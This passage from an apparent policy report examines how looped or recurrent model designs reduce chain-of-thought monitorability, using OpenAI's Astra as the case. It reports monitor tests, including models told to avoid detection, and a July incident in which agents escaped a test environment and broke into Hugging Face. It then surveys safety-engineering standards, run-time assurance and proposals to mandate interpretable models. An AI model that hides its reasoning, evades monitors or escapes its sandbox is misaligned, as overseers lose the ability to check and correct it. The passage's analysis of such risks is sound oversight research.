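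Depth is also a poor measure of how much work a model does at each step. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, has a high depth because its design includes long sequences of very small calculations. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their definition. They think the higher depth of Kimi-K3, another Chinese model, is a real but modest concern because it comes from a recurrent component.

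The measure has a more serious gap in how it handles communication between agents. If ordinary models began to exchange internal numbers instead of written messages, the measure would capture the change, because the opaque path would run from one model into the next. But Redwood Research acknowledges that the measure fails to track the same switch when the models are already deeply recurrent. The switch would matter a great deal to an overseer, because agents that reason privately but write to each other leave a record of what they agreed, and that record would disappear. A regulator that relied on depth alone would miss the switch, and Redwood Research proposes a separate measure for this case.

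### The Astra reports

Until September 2026, looped transformers were mainly a research topic. On 1 September, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used a new technique in its forthcoming model, Astra, which would make it and similar models reveal less of their "thinking". According to Hashim, the claim came from an anonymous person with knowledge of Astra's development, who identified the technique as recurrent depth. The report linked the technique to the design of Geiping and colleagues. It also indicated that OpenAI was limiting its use to keep the written reasoning legible, and that the loss of visibility was not necessarily a serious problem in Astra.

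The news still caused immediate alarm. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Buck Shlegeris, who leads the organisation, said that OpenAI would now be able to increase the recurrence massively. Both had in mind a case from July, when OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. Redwood Research helped to investigate, and Greenblatt said that the investigators had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought. The investigators would have had far less to read if the agents had reasoned in internal numbers.

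Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours. He said that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", released in 2023. He warned that confused reporting could start a race towards models that nobody can monitor. According to Fortune (2026), he also said that monitoring the chain of thought could become harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes", and promised more details of Astra's architecture later.

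OpenAI has publicly confirmed a limit on depth, but the claim that it uses recurrence comes from The Information's unnamed source. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny the claim, and that OpenAI pointed to his post when asked for more. Later coverage often treats the recurrence as confirmed too. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, for instance, states as fact that OpenAI changed the architecture to let its models think for longer before each token. That may well be right, but the number of loops, and whether OpenAI can increase it, remain unknown. Outsiders also cannot convert Pachocki's factor of two into a figure, because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture.

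If he is right, Astra is far from full latent reasoning. Twice the depth of a 2023 model would put it in or near the second row of the table above. Several researchers who had reacted strongly to the first report said they were relieved.

Another reply was that people were worrying about the wrong thing, because a loop merely makes a network deeper and developers have always been free to build deeper networks. Raschka, who writes technical guides to language models, questioned whether looping has any connection with hidden chains of thought. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, posted on the forum LessWrong the day after the report, argues that a 32-layer model that runs twice should be no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model that runs once. Its author guesses that the looped model might even be slightly easier to monitor, because using the same layers twice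 restricts what it can compute.

That seems correct for two models of equal depth, and both have the same opaque serial depth. But loops make depth easy to change. A developer who wants a 640-layer network has to train one, which is slow and expensive. A developer with a looped model may be able to train it with few loops and raise the number afterwards, much as Geiping and colleagues ran theirs at 64. Greenblatt welcomed Pachocki's figure but still had two worries, according to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*. He worried that OpenAI might have trained Astra for many loops and only restricted it in use, and that competitors would go further even if OpenAI did not.

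It is uncertain whether the largest models could use many loops. The LessWrong post's survey of the research, which an AI model compiled, suggests that larger looped models have used fewer loops. The model of Geiping and colleagues averaged 32 in training, while a later one with 20 billion parameters used two. In another experiment, small looped models got worse between three and six loops and failed completely at nine, although a modified version could train with up to 12. Nobody has published a test on the largest models, but if the pattern holds for them, a race to hundreds of loops is unlikely for practical reasons.

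It may also be possible to read the loops themselves. Researchers who commented on the post had worked with Geiping and colleagues' model and found they could decode its state after each loop into words. The model has to be able to stop after different numbers of loops, so its intermediate states need to be close to something it could write. But decoding yields only a word or so at a time, not connected reasoning. The model also doesn't depend on those words to continue, so they are weaker evidence than a chain of thought.

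### What OpenAI found in its own tests

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists reduced monitorability among the most important facts about the launch, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the evidence. In the main tests, OpenAI sets Astra a task and then questions another model, called the monitor, about Astra's conduct, for example whether a hint that the testers had planted influenced the answer. The monitor sees only the chain of thought, only the actions and outputs, or everything together. Its score depends on both catching the behaviour and avoiding false reports.

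The monitor did worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most lengths of reasoning when it saw only the chain of thought. It also generally did worse when it could see everything, but it did better on Astra when it saw only the actions. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to Astra's shorter chains of thought, some of which are empty or nearly so. The gap shrinks considerably when chains are of similar length. In two sets of tests, one on destructive actions and one on medical questions, Astra remained harder to monitor even when it wrote at length.

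The card also reports two abilities that matter for monitoring. The first is control over the chain of thought, which testers measure by giving the model an arbitrary instruction about its reasoning, such as to write it all in lower case. A model that cannot follow such an instruction probably cannot disguise its reasoning either. The second is the ability to solve problems without written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measured this as a time horizon, meaning how long people take to solve the competition mathematics problems that the model gets right half the time.

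| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Control over chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Control over the chain of thought (AI Security Institute) | 48% | 93% |
| Mathematics without written reasoning (AI Security Institute) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

On OpenAI's test of control, the older GPT-5.5 scored 1.7%. The institute cautioned that it had little time for testing and that some of the mathematics problems might have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the mathematics figure. It found Astra's reasoning compressed but generally understandable, and made no claim about how well the model can be monitored overall.

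When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded on tasks that need little written reasoning, but OpenAI found no sign that it could hide long reasoning inside unrelated text. This is roughly what one would expect of a model whose depth has grown but is still limited. OpenAI said it released Astra despite the decline because it judged the model better behaved than Sol overall. Whenever Astra uses tools, OpenAI monitors its actions as well as its chain of thought. OpenAI had already promised extra monitoring of the chain of thought in *Path to Astra* (2026), published the same day as The Information's report.

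### Recurrence or general capability

OpenAI's staff attributed the decline mainly to Astra's greater capability. Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at the company, said that neither architecture changes nor direct training pressure on the chain of thought caused it. In its card, OpenAI says it is confident that architectural changes do not account for the increase in control over the chain of thought. Unlike in earlier models, this control rose during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers.

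This evidence is good but limited. A model keeps the same architecture throughout that stage, so the architecture alone cannot explain a rise during it. A cap on depth would not have prevented the rise, and measuring opaque serial depth would not have detected it. But the argument concerns control, and extra depth would probably first affect what a model can do without writing. OpenAI reports that control and the ability to work without writing have risen together, so if looping increased the latter, it might have indirectly contributed to control.

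A rough calculation shows why the factor of two may matter more than it seems to. An earlier study of models reasoning without text, which shares an author with *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, estimated that 1.3 times as many layers would double a model's time horizon. At that rate, doubling the layers would multiply the horizon by about six. The institute measured a nearly ninefold increase from Sol to Astra, so a modest change in depth could, in principle, explain much of the jump.

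The calculation cannot show that it did. Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4, so the change from Sol could be much smaller than a doubling. The study's author has little confidence in the exact figure of 1.3 and expects repeated layers to add less than new ones. Better training data and contamination can also raise the horizon. Redwood Research calls the cause of the decline unclear, but considers the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant part of the cause.

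OpenAI's account seems to have moved in that direction. In November 2026, the business magazine Inc. Russia reported on a study in which OpenAI researchers compared models from GPT-5 to Astra. According to the magazine, the researchers linked the loss of transparency to architecture, training methods and the wish to save computing power, as well as to growing capability. They also cautioned that control over the chain of thought is only an indirect sign of risk, since models with more of it did not always do better at avoiding monitors. This summary is second-hand and gives no figure for how much of the loss is due to architecture, but if it is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with Korbak's explanation in September.

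Recurrence, if Astra uses it, most plausibly accounts for some of the increase in unwritten ability, while training accounts for much of the increase in control. OpenAI could test this by running Astra with fewer loops and repeating the measurements, or by training two smaller models that differ only in the loop. Outsiders cannot do either. Korbak, who had been trying to find the cause of the rise in control, was one of three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed around the start of October. Understanding AI reports that all three had raised concerns about keeping models legible. OpenAI said that they had mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute its account.

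OpenAI has since described a monitoring system that depends less on text. In late October, Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reported that the system's first layer looks for patterns in a model's internal activity, before other models review the reasoning and actions. When OpenAI replayed the recorded Hugging Face incident through the system, it raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face. Those agents had written out much of their reasoning, so the replay does not show how well the system would monitor agents that wrote out less.

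## How safety engineering limits the software it will certify

A law on how developers may build language models would be new, but engineers have worked under comparable rules for decades. Standards for railway signals, chemical plants and aircraft restrict which programs may perform safety tasks, and some explicitly advise against machine learning. Supporters of a restricted-model mandate can cite these standards as precedent, but the strength of that precedent depends on what the standards restrict and whether the restrictions have made software safer.

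### Safety integrity levels

A slide presentation from ISA SafeSec (2024) explains a safety function using the example of a pressure vessel. A sensor measures the pressure, a programmable controller compares the reading with a limit, and a valve shuts if the pressure is too high. The safety integrity level (SIL) expresses how reliably this chain has to work, on a scale from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest.

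Suppose the pressure becomes dangerous about once every five years, and the owner can tolerate one rupture in 10,000 years. The chain may then fail at most once in every 2,000 times the plant needs it. For functions that a plant rarely needs, SIL 2 allows between one failure in 100 and one in 1,000, and SIL 3 between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, so this chain needs SIL 3.

Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks from records of similar valves. Such records help much less with software, which does not wear out and whose faults are in the design from the start. If a program completes about 6,000 realistic trials without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 2,000 trials. But a SIL 4 function that works continuously must fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours. Showing that with the same confidence by testing alone would take some 300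 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years.

IEC 61508, the general standard from which many industries derive their own, does not rely on testing alone. For each safety integrity level, it lists techniques for designing, writing and checking software, and grades how strongly it recommends each one. Where no feasible test would find the dangerous behaviour, engineers restrict the ways in which it could arise, and this reasoning resembles the first premise of the case for a mandate.

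### The entries on artificial intelligence

The best-known restriction on AI in IEC 61508 is a table row in the 2010 edition that makes no recommendation for or against AI at SIL 1 and marks it "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) treats this as advice against AI in general. It attributes that advice to the difficulty of showing that such software meets its specification, behaves predictably, and is simple enough to understand and test.

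The row's full title, "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", is much narrower and refers to software that uses AI to predict and correct faults in a running system. *AI at work* (2021) notes that the standard's guidance calls AI a very efficient way to do this. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) traces the advice to dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system changes its structure while it runs. A network that developers train in advance, freeze, and use to spot people on a railway line neither corrects faults nor reconfigures anything, so on a literal reading the row does not cover it. The network would still be hard to certify, because the rest of the standard calls for engineers to trace each part of a program to a stated requirement.

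The rail industry has since adopted the broad version. EN 50128, the older European standard for railway software, also referred only to AI for fault correction. Its successor, EN 50716, advises against "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" at every SIL. CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, published it as *Railway Applications* (2023). The changeover has taken several years. In Slovakia, for example, the national version of EN 50128 lapsed only on 30 October 2026, according to ÚNMS SR's *Railway Applications* (2024).

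The table lists the entries on AI alongside some of the rail standard's other entries. "Basic" is the rail category for software below SIL 1.

| Technique | Basic | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI for fault correction (IEC 61508, 2010) | Outside the standard | Neutral | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| AI and machine learning (EN 50716) | Neutral | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |
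| Dynamic reconfiguration (EN 50716) | Neutral | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| Formal proof of a component (EN 50716) | Neutral | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| A coding standard (EN 50716) | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Mandatory | Mandatory |

"Not recommended" is weaker than a ban. A developer who uses such a technique has to explain why in the project's quality plan, and the independent assessor may accept the explanation. If the developer instead uses one of the standard's approved combinations of techniques, the assessor must accept the choice and check only that the developer applied it correctly. Machine learning is hard to justify in practice because, according to CENELEC, there is no generally recognised good practice for verifying it that a developer could cite.

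According to CENELEC's *EN 50716:2023* (2023), the standard is harmonised under the EU directive on rail interoperability. Harmonised standards are normally voluntary, but a company that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

### Reasons that go beyond opacity

In an annex to the rail standard, CENELEC describes four problems with machine learning and says it is not confident that existing or foreseeable techniques can solve them. Developers can't be sure that the training data include every situation that matters. Engineers can't analyse the structure of the trained software, so they don't know how much of it their tests have exercised. People use machine learning where they can't write a full specification, so they have nothing exact to check the learned function against. Because the software has learned correlations instead of causes, a tiny change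 to an image can change what it recognises.

Only the second of these reasons concerns hidden behaviour. A railway engineer could inspect every line of a five-line points score, but the score might still come from unrepresentative records, depend on a coincidence, or lack a specification. EN 50716 advises against points scores fitted to data as well as neural networks, since both are machine learning, and it does so partly because of problems that a readable model can still have. The standard is therefore an awkward precedent for a mandate that would exclude neural networks and admit points scores.

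The rules for ordinary code are a closer precedent. EN 50716 highly recommends "analysable programs", which have small components, few possible paths through each, and a simple relation between inputs and outputs. At SIL 3 and 4 it requires a coding standard and controls on global variables, which any part of a program can read or change. IEC 61508 similarly discourages creating objects while a program runs and recommends limiting the use of pointers, interrupts and recursion. A program can be correct without following any of these rules, but the standards restrict the class of programs so that people and tools can check them, much as a cap on a decision tree's leaves makes the depth check possible.

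Industries differ in how strictly they limit AI. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* says that AI is banned at high integrity levels under the nuclear standard IEC 60880 and the aviation standard DO-178C, and that the car industry's standard, ISO 26262, does not mention it. "Banned" is too strong for aviation, because DO-178C has no rule against AI by name. It does require engineers to trace code to requirements and to show that their tests exercise it, which they cannot usefully do for a network's learned weights. In *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an older blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, a company engineer was puzzled that carmakers seemed to be using AI widely when the general functional safety standard advised against it.

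Some safety researchers think fixed lists of techniques are the wrong approach. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes that developers write an assurance case, a structured argument that the measures they chose are sufficient for this particular system. This would suit machine learning better, since nobody knows which measures work in general. However, the outcome would depend on how well the assessor can find flaws in the argument, and the assessor can't find a flaw that comes from a fault no one can see.

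### Classes based on what engineers can verify

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, set out a more flexible scheme in 2024. The scheme sorts AI technology by whether engineers have methods to show that it has the properties a safety system needs. India adopted the report unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

- Class I covers technology that they can develop and review under existing safety standards.
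- Class II covers technology for which existing standards are not enough, but additional methods can fill the gap.
- Class III covers technology for which no known set of methods is enough.

A system can contain parts from different classes. The libraries that run a neural network are ordinary code, which engineers can review line by line, so they can be Class I. The trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

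The scheme combines the class with a usage level, which describes how the system uses the AI. In the pressure-vessel example, a network that decides when to shut the valve falls under level A1, and one that only diagnoses faults inside the safety system falls under A2. Level B covers AI that helps engineers develop the safety system but is not part of it. Level C covers AI outside the safety function that can still affect it, such as a network that runs the plant and so influences how often the pressure rises. Level D covers AI that is isolated so that it cannot affect the safety function.

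At levels A to C, Class I technology can follow existing standards, Class II needs additional requirements, and Class III has no accepted route. Level D allows any class and is the only level where the AI may keep learning in operation. The report restricts learning because, as its introduction explains, a system that keeps learning gradually moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested.

This restricts model classes without using a fixed list of banned architectures. The boundary moves when someone invents a better way to verify a model, so the rule doesn't make today's gaps in knowledge permanent. The same kind of network could also be Class II for one task and Class III for another. The drawback is that a developer may not know whether a design is admissible until an assessor has judged the methods used to verify it.

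TR 5469 also cautions that explaining what the middle layers of a network do does not justify calling it safe, because unexplained processing in other layers could invalidate that conclusion. The report mentions another option, which is for a person to extract some of what a model has learned and rewrite it as conventional software. The safety system would then contain only the rewritten version, which engineers could check in the usual way.

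TR 5469 offers guidance but sets no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, would set them, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. TS 22440 is unfinished. The comment period on a committee draft of its third part, which gives worked examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*.

BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* describes a draft third edition of IEC 61508, the general standard, which would apply to Class I software directly and to Class II software only in combination with TS 22440. The clause setting out this rule does not mention Class III. The corresponding clause in the BSI draft of the software part does, but leaves unclear whether the standard would cover such software. IEC's entry for the new edition, *Functional safety of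 electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), gives 13 November 2026 as the close of voting and lists a clarification of the scope on AI among the changes.

Formal requirements alone will not supply the missing methods. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024), a commentary on TR 5469, calls it an open question how to verify and validate machine-learning components in safety-critical uses. A draft amendment to the rail standard EN 50716 (CENELEC, *Railway Applications*, 2026) adds guidance on AI, including generative AI, and on using AI tools during software development, but no new technical requirements. CENELEC expects to publish the amendment in April 2027.

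### Learning in operation: aircraft and medical devices

Aviation regulators have started to accept machine learning, provided the model stops learning before they approve it. *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), covers models that developers train and freeze before use, but not models that keep adjusting themselves in flight. Level 1 systems assist a person, and level 2 systems work with a person who can still take over. The paper does not cover level 3 systems, which act with little or no human oversight.

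For neural networks, EASA asks for what it calls learning assurance, which is evidence about the data, the training process and the model's performance on cases not used in training. It does not exclude a network for being unreadable. In November 2025 the agency published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, a formal proposal to turn this approach into detailed specifications and guidance for the same two levels, with comments due by February 2026.

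Industry engineers have been writing a matching process standard, which SAE International calls ARP6983 and its European counterpart EUROCAE calls ED-324. It was still a draft when EASA published its proposal, and it too concentrated on models trained offline. These limits are easier to enforce than a definition of readability, since an inspector can compare two files to confirm that a model's parameters have not changed. But a frozen network can still contain a backdoor, which this comparison would not detect.

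The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began with a similar limit on medical devices and then relaxed it. In a 2019 discussion paper, the agency noted that the AI devices it had cleared typically used "locked" algorithms, which always give the same result for the same input and do not change with use. A manufacturer that retrained its model, even if only to make it more accurate, might have to submit the device for review again.

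Congress provided an alternative in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on it for AI devices two years later. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. The plan describes the intended changes and how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and includes an assessment of their benefits and risks. Suppose a hospital uses a model to find tumours in x-rays, and the manufacturer expects to retrain it for new scanners. The plan could specify which images the manufacturer will use to test the retrained model, the minimum share of tumours it must find, and what happens if it falls short. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Changes outside the plan may still need one.

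A plan of this kind is an outcome rule for future versions of a model. The FDA does not require models to be readable, and it has authorised more than a thousand AI-enabled devices, many of which use neural networks. This shows that a strict regulator can work without limiting the model class. The authorised devices could still have hidden faults, since tests of this kind can miss rare ones.

### Whether restricting the code reduces faults

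Engineers have good arguments for all these limits, but little experimental evidence. Critical systems that follow the standards have often worked well, but their makers also test more, hire independent assessors and change the software less often. So it is hard to tell how much of their safety comes from restricting the class of program.

The closest test of such a restriction concerns MISRA C, a set of rules for writing C programs. The car industry wrote the rules, and other makers of embedded software later adopted them. The rules define a restricted class of C programs by forbidding or limiting constructions that the language allows but programmers easily get wrong. Software can check most of the rules.

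Boogerd and Moonen (2008), in *Assessing the Value of Coding Standards*, examined the 2004 edition of the rules using the history of an industrial software project. They used a checking tool to find the lines that broke each rule, and records of later repairs to find the lines involved in faults. If a rule prevents faults, the lines that break it should be faulty more often than lines picked at random.

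The project's code broke 72 of the rules. For nine of them, the offending lines were significantly more likely than random ones to be involved in a fault. For 29 rules, no offending line was involved in a known fault. Some of the nine positive results may be due to chance, which alone could produce three or four in 72 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold. Boogerd and Moonen also found that, overall, more violations went with fewer observed faults.

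They concluded that full compliance might have made this software less reliable. Any change to a program may introduce a fault, so a team that rewrites thousands of harmless lines to satisfy a rule may add more faults than it removes. A follow-up, *Evaluating the Relation Between Coding Standard Violations and Faults Within and Across Software Versions* (2009), added a larger project and found ten rules that significantly predicted where faults were. They advised choosing rules that have proved useful for the kind of software in question rather than insisting on all of them.

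The analogy with AI is loose. Boogerd and Moonen studied existing code that broke the rules, and teams that write compliant code from the start would not face the risk of rewriting it. They could count only known faults, whereas a mandate is meant to protect against undiscovered ones too. Coding rules can also be useful because they let analysis tools work, even if breaking them seldom causes a fault directly. Still, the result is a reason for caution about a mandate. Only a minority of the rules in a respected standard had measurable support, so a restriction that experienced engineers find plausible may do little for safety. A regulator that borrowed a whole list of permitted designs from engineering practice would have no reason to expect a larger share of its restrictions to have such support.

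### An unrestricted component with a simple guard

Engineers can also use software that they cannot fully verify, through a method called run-time assurance. A complex component runs the system, while a simple monitor checks it and can switch control to a simple backup. Only the monitor, the switch and the backup need to meet the strict rules. ASTM International, a standards organisation, describes the method for aircraft in its standard F3269, first published in 2017 and revised in 2021.

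An earlier form is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). In his example, the Boeing 777, the normal flight controller is sophisticated software designed to get the best performance from the aircraft. A secondary controller uses simpler control laws based on those of the older 747. The normal controller can fly the aircraft as long as the aircraft stays within conditions from which the secondary controller could recover.

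The difficult part is choosing when to switch. Imagine an unmanned cargo aircraft that flies over flat ground at 100 metres per second, with a neural network as its autopilot. The backup knows one manoeuvre, which is to level the wings and pull up with a net upward acceleration of about 9.8 m/s². The monitor has to intervene while there is still enough height for that manoeuvre to work:

minimum height = v·t·sin θ + (v²/a)(1 − cos θ) + margin

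Here v is the speed, θ is the angle of descent, t is the delay before the backup takes effect, and a is the acceleration of the pull-up. The first term is the height lost during the delay and the second is the height lost while the aircraft curves out of its dive. With a delay of one second and a margin of 50 metres for errors in measurement, the results are:

| Angle of descent | Lost during the delay | Lost in the pull-up | Height at which the backup takes over |
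|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 17 m | 15 m | About 83 m |
| 30° | 50 m | 137 m | About 237 m |

If the network puts the aircraft into a 30° dive, the monitor takes over at 237 metres and the aircraft levels out about 50 metres above the ground. The monitor responds the same way whether the network misread a sensor or a contractor planted a backdoor that triggers a dive when a particular pattern appears on the ground. It uses only the aircraft's height, speed and angle of descent, and an engineer could check its whole program by hand. The US Air Force's F-16 fighters carry a system that works on the same principle, with the pilot in place of the neural network.

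A fixed limit would work much worse. If the monitor acted only at 50 metres, an aircraft in a 30° dive would hit the ground, because the manoeuvre takes 187 metres including the delay. If it always acted at 237 metres, the network could never fly low, even in a gentle descent. TR 5469 warns of both problems. An aircraft does not respond instantly to its controls, so a limit has to allow for where it is heading. A limit that is too tight leaves the AI doing little more than imitating the limiter.

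The method depends on a backup that can always bring the system to a safe state. The pressure vessel has one, since shutting down the plant is safe. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, and the pull-up described above would not help if the engine had failed or a mountain stood in the way. The monitor also has to measure the right quantities accurately. If its altimeter reads 200 metres too high, it will act too late, however simple and correct its program is.

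Run-time assurance fails when no simple monitor can recognise danger. Suppose the cargo aircraft has a second network that uses camera images to report whether the runway is clear. The dangerous error is reporting a clear runway when a vehicle is on it. A monitor could not detect that error from speed and height, and one that looked for vehicles in the images would need most of the ability of the network it was checking. TR 5469 allows a monitor to use AI, but its designers must then justify why it would not fail in the same situations. The monitor also cannot rely on the network's own confidence score, since a network can give a wrong answer a high score. A different sensor, such as ground radar that tracks vehicles, would be a better check if the airport has one.

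Dangerous decisions about people can be just as hard to recognise. For the lender's network, a short program could block any approval that breaks a fixed policy, such as a loan to someone with a recent bankruptcy. It could not detect a wrongful refusal, because an applicant who would have repaid looks the same when the decision is made as one who would have defaulted. The lender could send every doubtful case to a points score, but it has no simple monitor to pick out those cases. Language models that act on computers raise the same difficulty. A short program can block all connections to outside machines, but if the model's work requires some connections, the program cannot distinguish a repair from an attack in the code the model sends through them.

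## Proposals to require readable models for decisions about people

If no monitor can recognise a wrongful refusal, preventing one requires examining the model that makes the decisions. Researchers, legislators and courts have tried to write rules based on this idea for lending, parole, welfare and policing. Hardly any of these rules would ban neural networks outright. Some would allow an unreadable model only where no readable one performs as well, and others exclude a narrower kind of system, such as one that rewrites its own rules.

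### Rudin's two mandates

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, offered two possible mandates for discussion. The stronger one, a conditional ban, would forbid deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model exists that performs equally well. The weaker one would let an organisation introduce a black box but require it to publish how accurate interpretable methods are at the same task.

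Suppose the lender tests its network on many pairs of past applicants, with one defaulter in each pair, and the network picks out the defaulter 80% of the time. If a five-line score is also right 80% of the time, the conditional ban rules out the network. If the score is right 78% of the time, the network is lawful, even if the extra two points make little practical difference. The duty to report would allow the network in both cases, but the public could see the gap and judge whether it justified a model that nobody can read. Rudin thinks this weaker rule might have a similar effect to the ban, since it forces organisations to try interpretable methods and exposes them to criticism if they do so carelessly.

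She turns to the law because companies can make more money from secret models than from readable ones. She compares COMPAS, the secret tool that American courts use to predict rearrest, with a list of three rules that a computer found in data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. She reports that the two are about equally accurate. Nobody could make much money from the list, because anyone can copy it. A company that sells a complicated secret model earns a fee for it, and loses nothing if a typing error in the data keeps someone in prison.

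Under the conditional ban, a company that sold an opaque model would be accountable if an equally accurate transparent model existed. Rudin suggests treating such a sale as a form of false advertising. She proposes paying the developers of readable models a lump sum and releasing their work to the public. She accepts that a mandate applied too broadly could drive companies out of fields where machine learning would help.

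COMPAS is an awkward example to use in arguing for a rule about model classes, because experts designed it by hand and it is a black box only because it is secret. A requirement to use readable models would cover it, but so would a requirement to publish the model.

### The version for the Senate

In late 2023 Rudin took a stricter proposal to an AI forum organised by the US Senate's leaders. Her written statement, *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, proposes keeping black boxes out of decisions with grave consequences for a person, unless no interpretable model of equal accuracy "can be constructed". She says the rule should cover, at a minimum, bail and parole, home-purchase loans, and many healthcare decisions. She would exempt models that are 100% accurate and cases where a person can easily check the result.

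Under the earlier wording, a lender could use its network until somebody produced a readable model that matched it. Under the later wording, the lender would apparently have to show that nobody could build such a model, which is very hard to prove. A workable law would probably have to require a reasonable search for one instead.

The statement also limits the proposal to tabular data, the kind that fits in a spreadsheet, and to outcomes that are inherently uncertain, such as whether a borrower will default. Rudin accepts that vision, speech and language generation benefit from very complex models, so her mandate would not cover chatbots. For images, she recommends neural networks designed to show their reasoning. One identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of typical pictures of each species and adding up the similarity scores. A law banning all neural networks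 would therefore prohibit some models she regards as interpretable.

The forum did not lead to a mandate. In May 2024, a bipartisan group of senators published a roadmap for AI policy. They acknowledged that opaque systems may be unacceptable where existing law requires a clear understanding of how an automated system works, and left it to Senate committees to look for gaps in the law.

### Her case against explanations

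A lender could keep the network and explain each decision afterwards. Rudin argues that such explanations can misdescribe the model, and she also has several practical objections to this approach.

An explanation can be accurate and still leave out what matters. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most affected a network's output, but it doesn't show how the network used them. In Cynthia Rudin's example, the map that supposedly explains why a photograph shows a Siberian husky looks almost the same as the one for why it might show a flute. People who see only the map for the correct answer may come away with unjustified confidence in the network.

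A decision-maker may also need to combine the model's output with facts that the model lacks. COMPAS does not account for how serious the current charge is, and Rudin suspects that many judges are unaware of this. A judge who has only the score might ignore the charge, or allow for it without knowing how much difference it should make. Seeing the formula would let the judge know that the charge still had to be weighed.

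Complexity also leads to clerical mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three. This is a good argument for short models, but it has little to do with whether a model is readable. A published points score with 130 entries would have as many typing errors, although the person it scored could find them.

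Some lenders favour counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change that would have reversed the decision, such as the applicant having $1,000 less debt. Rudin objects that the smallest change differs from person to person, since one applicant can easily pay off $1,000 and another would find it easier to get a better job. The explanation also does not help a loan officer who knows something about the applicant that is not on the form.

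In her Senate statement, she called LIME and SHAP, two popular programs that estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction, ineffective and untrustworthy. Her arguments don't support so strong a claim, because an approximate method can still help a developer find obvious faults, provided nobody relies on it to justify a particular refusal. Most of the field has not followed her. In Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI’s Black Boxes*, an interview from April 2023, she said that she had not convinced the researchers who work on explanations, whose approach still dominated. One reason she gave is that examining a black box is easier than replacing it.

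### Public agencies in New York

The AI Now Institute (2017), a research centre at New York University, called for an end to black-box systems in core public institutions before Rudin's paper appeared. The recommendation, in *Let’s begin by removing ‘black box’ algorithms from core public agencies*, covers agencies responsible for areas such as criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education, and applies to systems they buy as well as those they build.

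In the AI Now Institute's *AI experts want to end black box algorithms in government*, "black box" means a system opaque to outside scrutiny rather than a model too complex to follow, so the recommendation is not necessarily a ban on a class of models. Kate Crawford, one of the institute's founders, said that an agency could disclose how a system performs without disclosing its code. As a fallback, the institute recommended that such systems at least be open to public auditing, testing and review. An agency could meet that standard with a neural network, as long as outsiders could test it.

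One of the institute's examples, a lawsuit by teachers in Texas, fits this reading. The Houston school district had used scores from a private company's secret formula in deciding which teachers to dismiss. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' claim go ahead because they had no way to check their scores, and the district settled. The judge was concerned that the formula was secret, not that it belonged to a class of models that people can't read.

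New York's City Council was then considering a bill on the transparency and testing of the city's algorithms. The law it passed only set up a task force, which reported in 2019 and proposed no ban on any kind of model. By then the AI Now Institute had moved on to algorithmic impact assessments, in which an agency examines a system's likely effects before using it. Its *AI Now 2018 Report* (2018) lists this work. Inverse reported that agencies would have to publish when and how they use algorithms. This would require disclosure but leave the choice of model to the agency.

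### The House of Lords and deep networks

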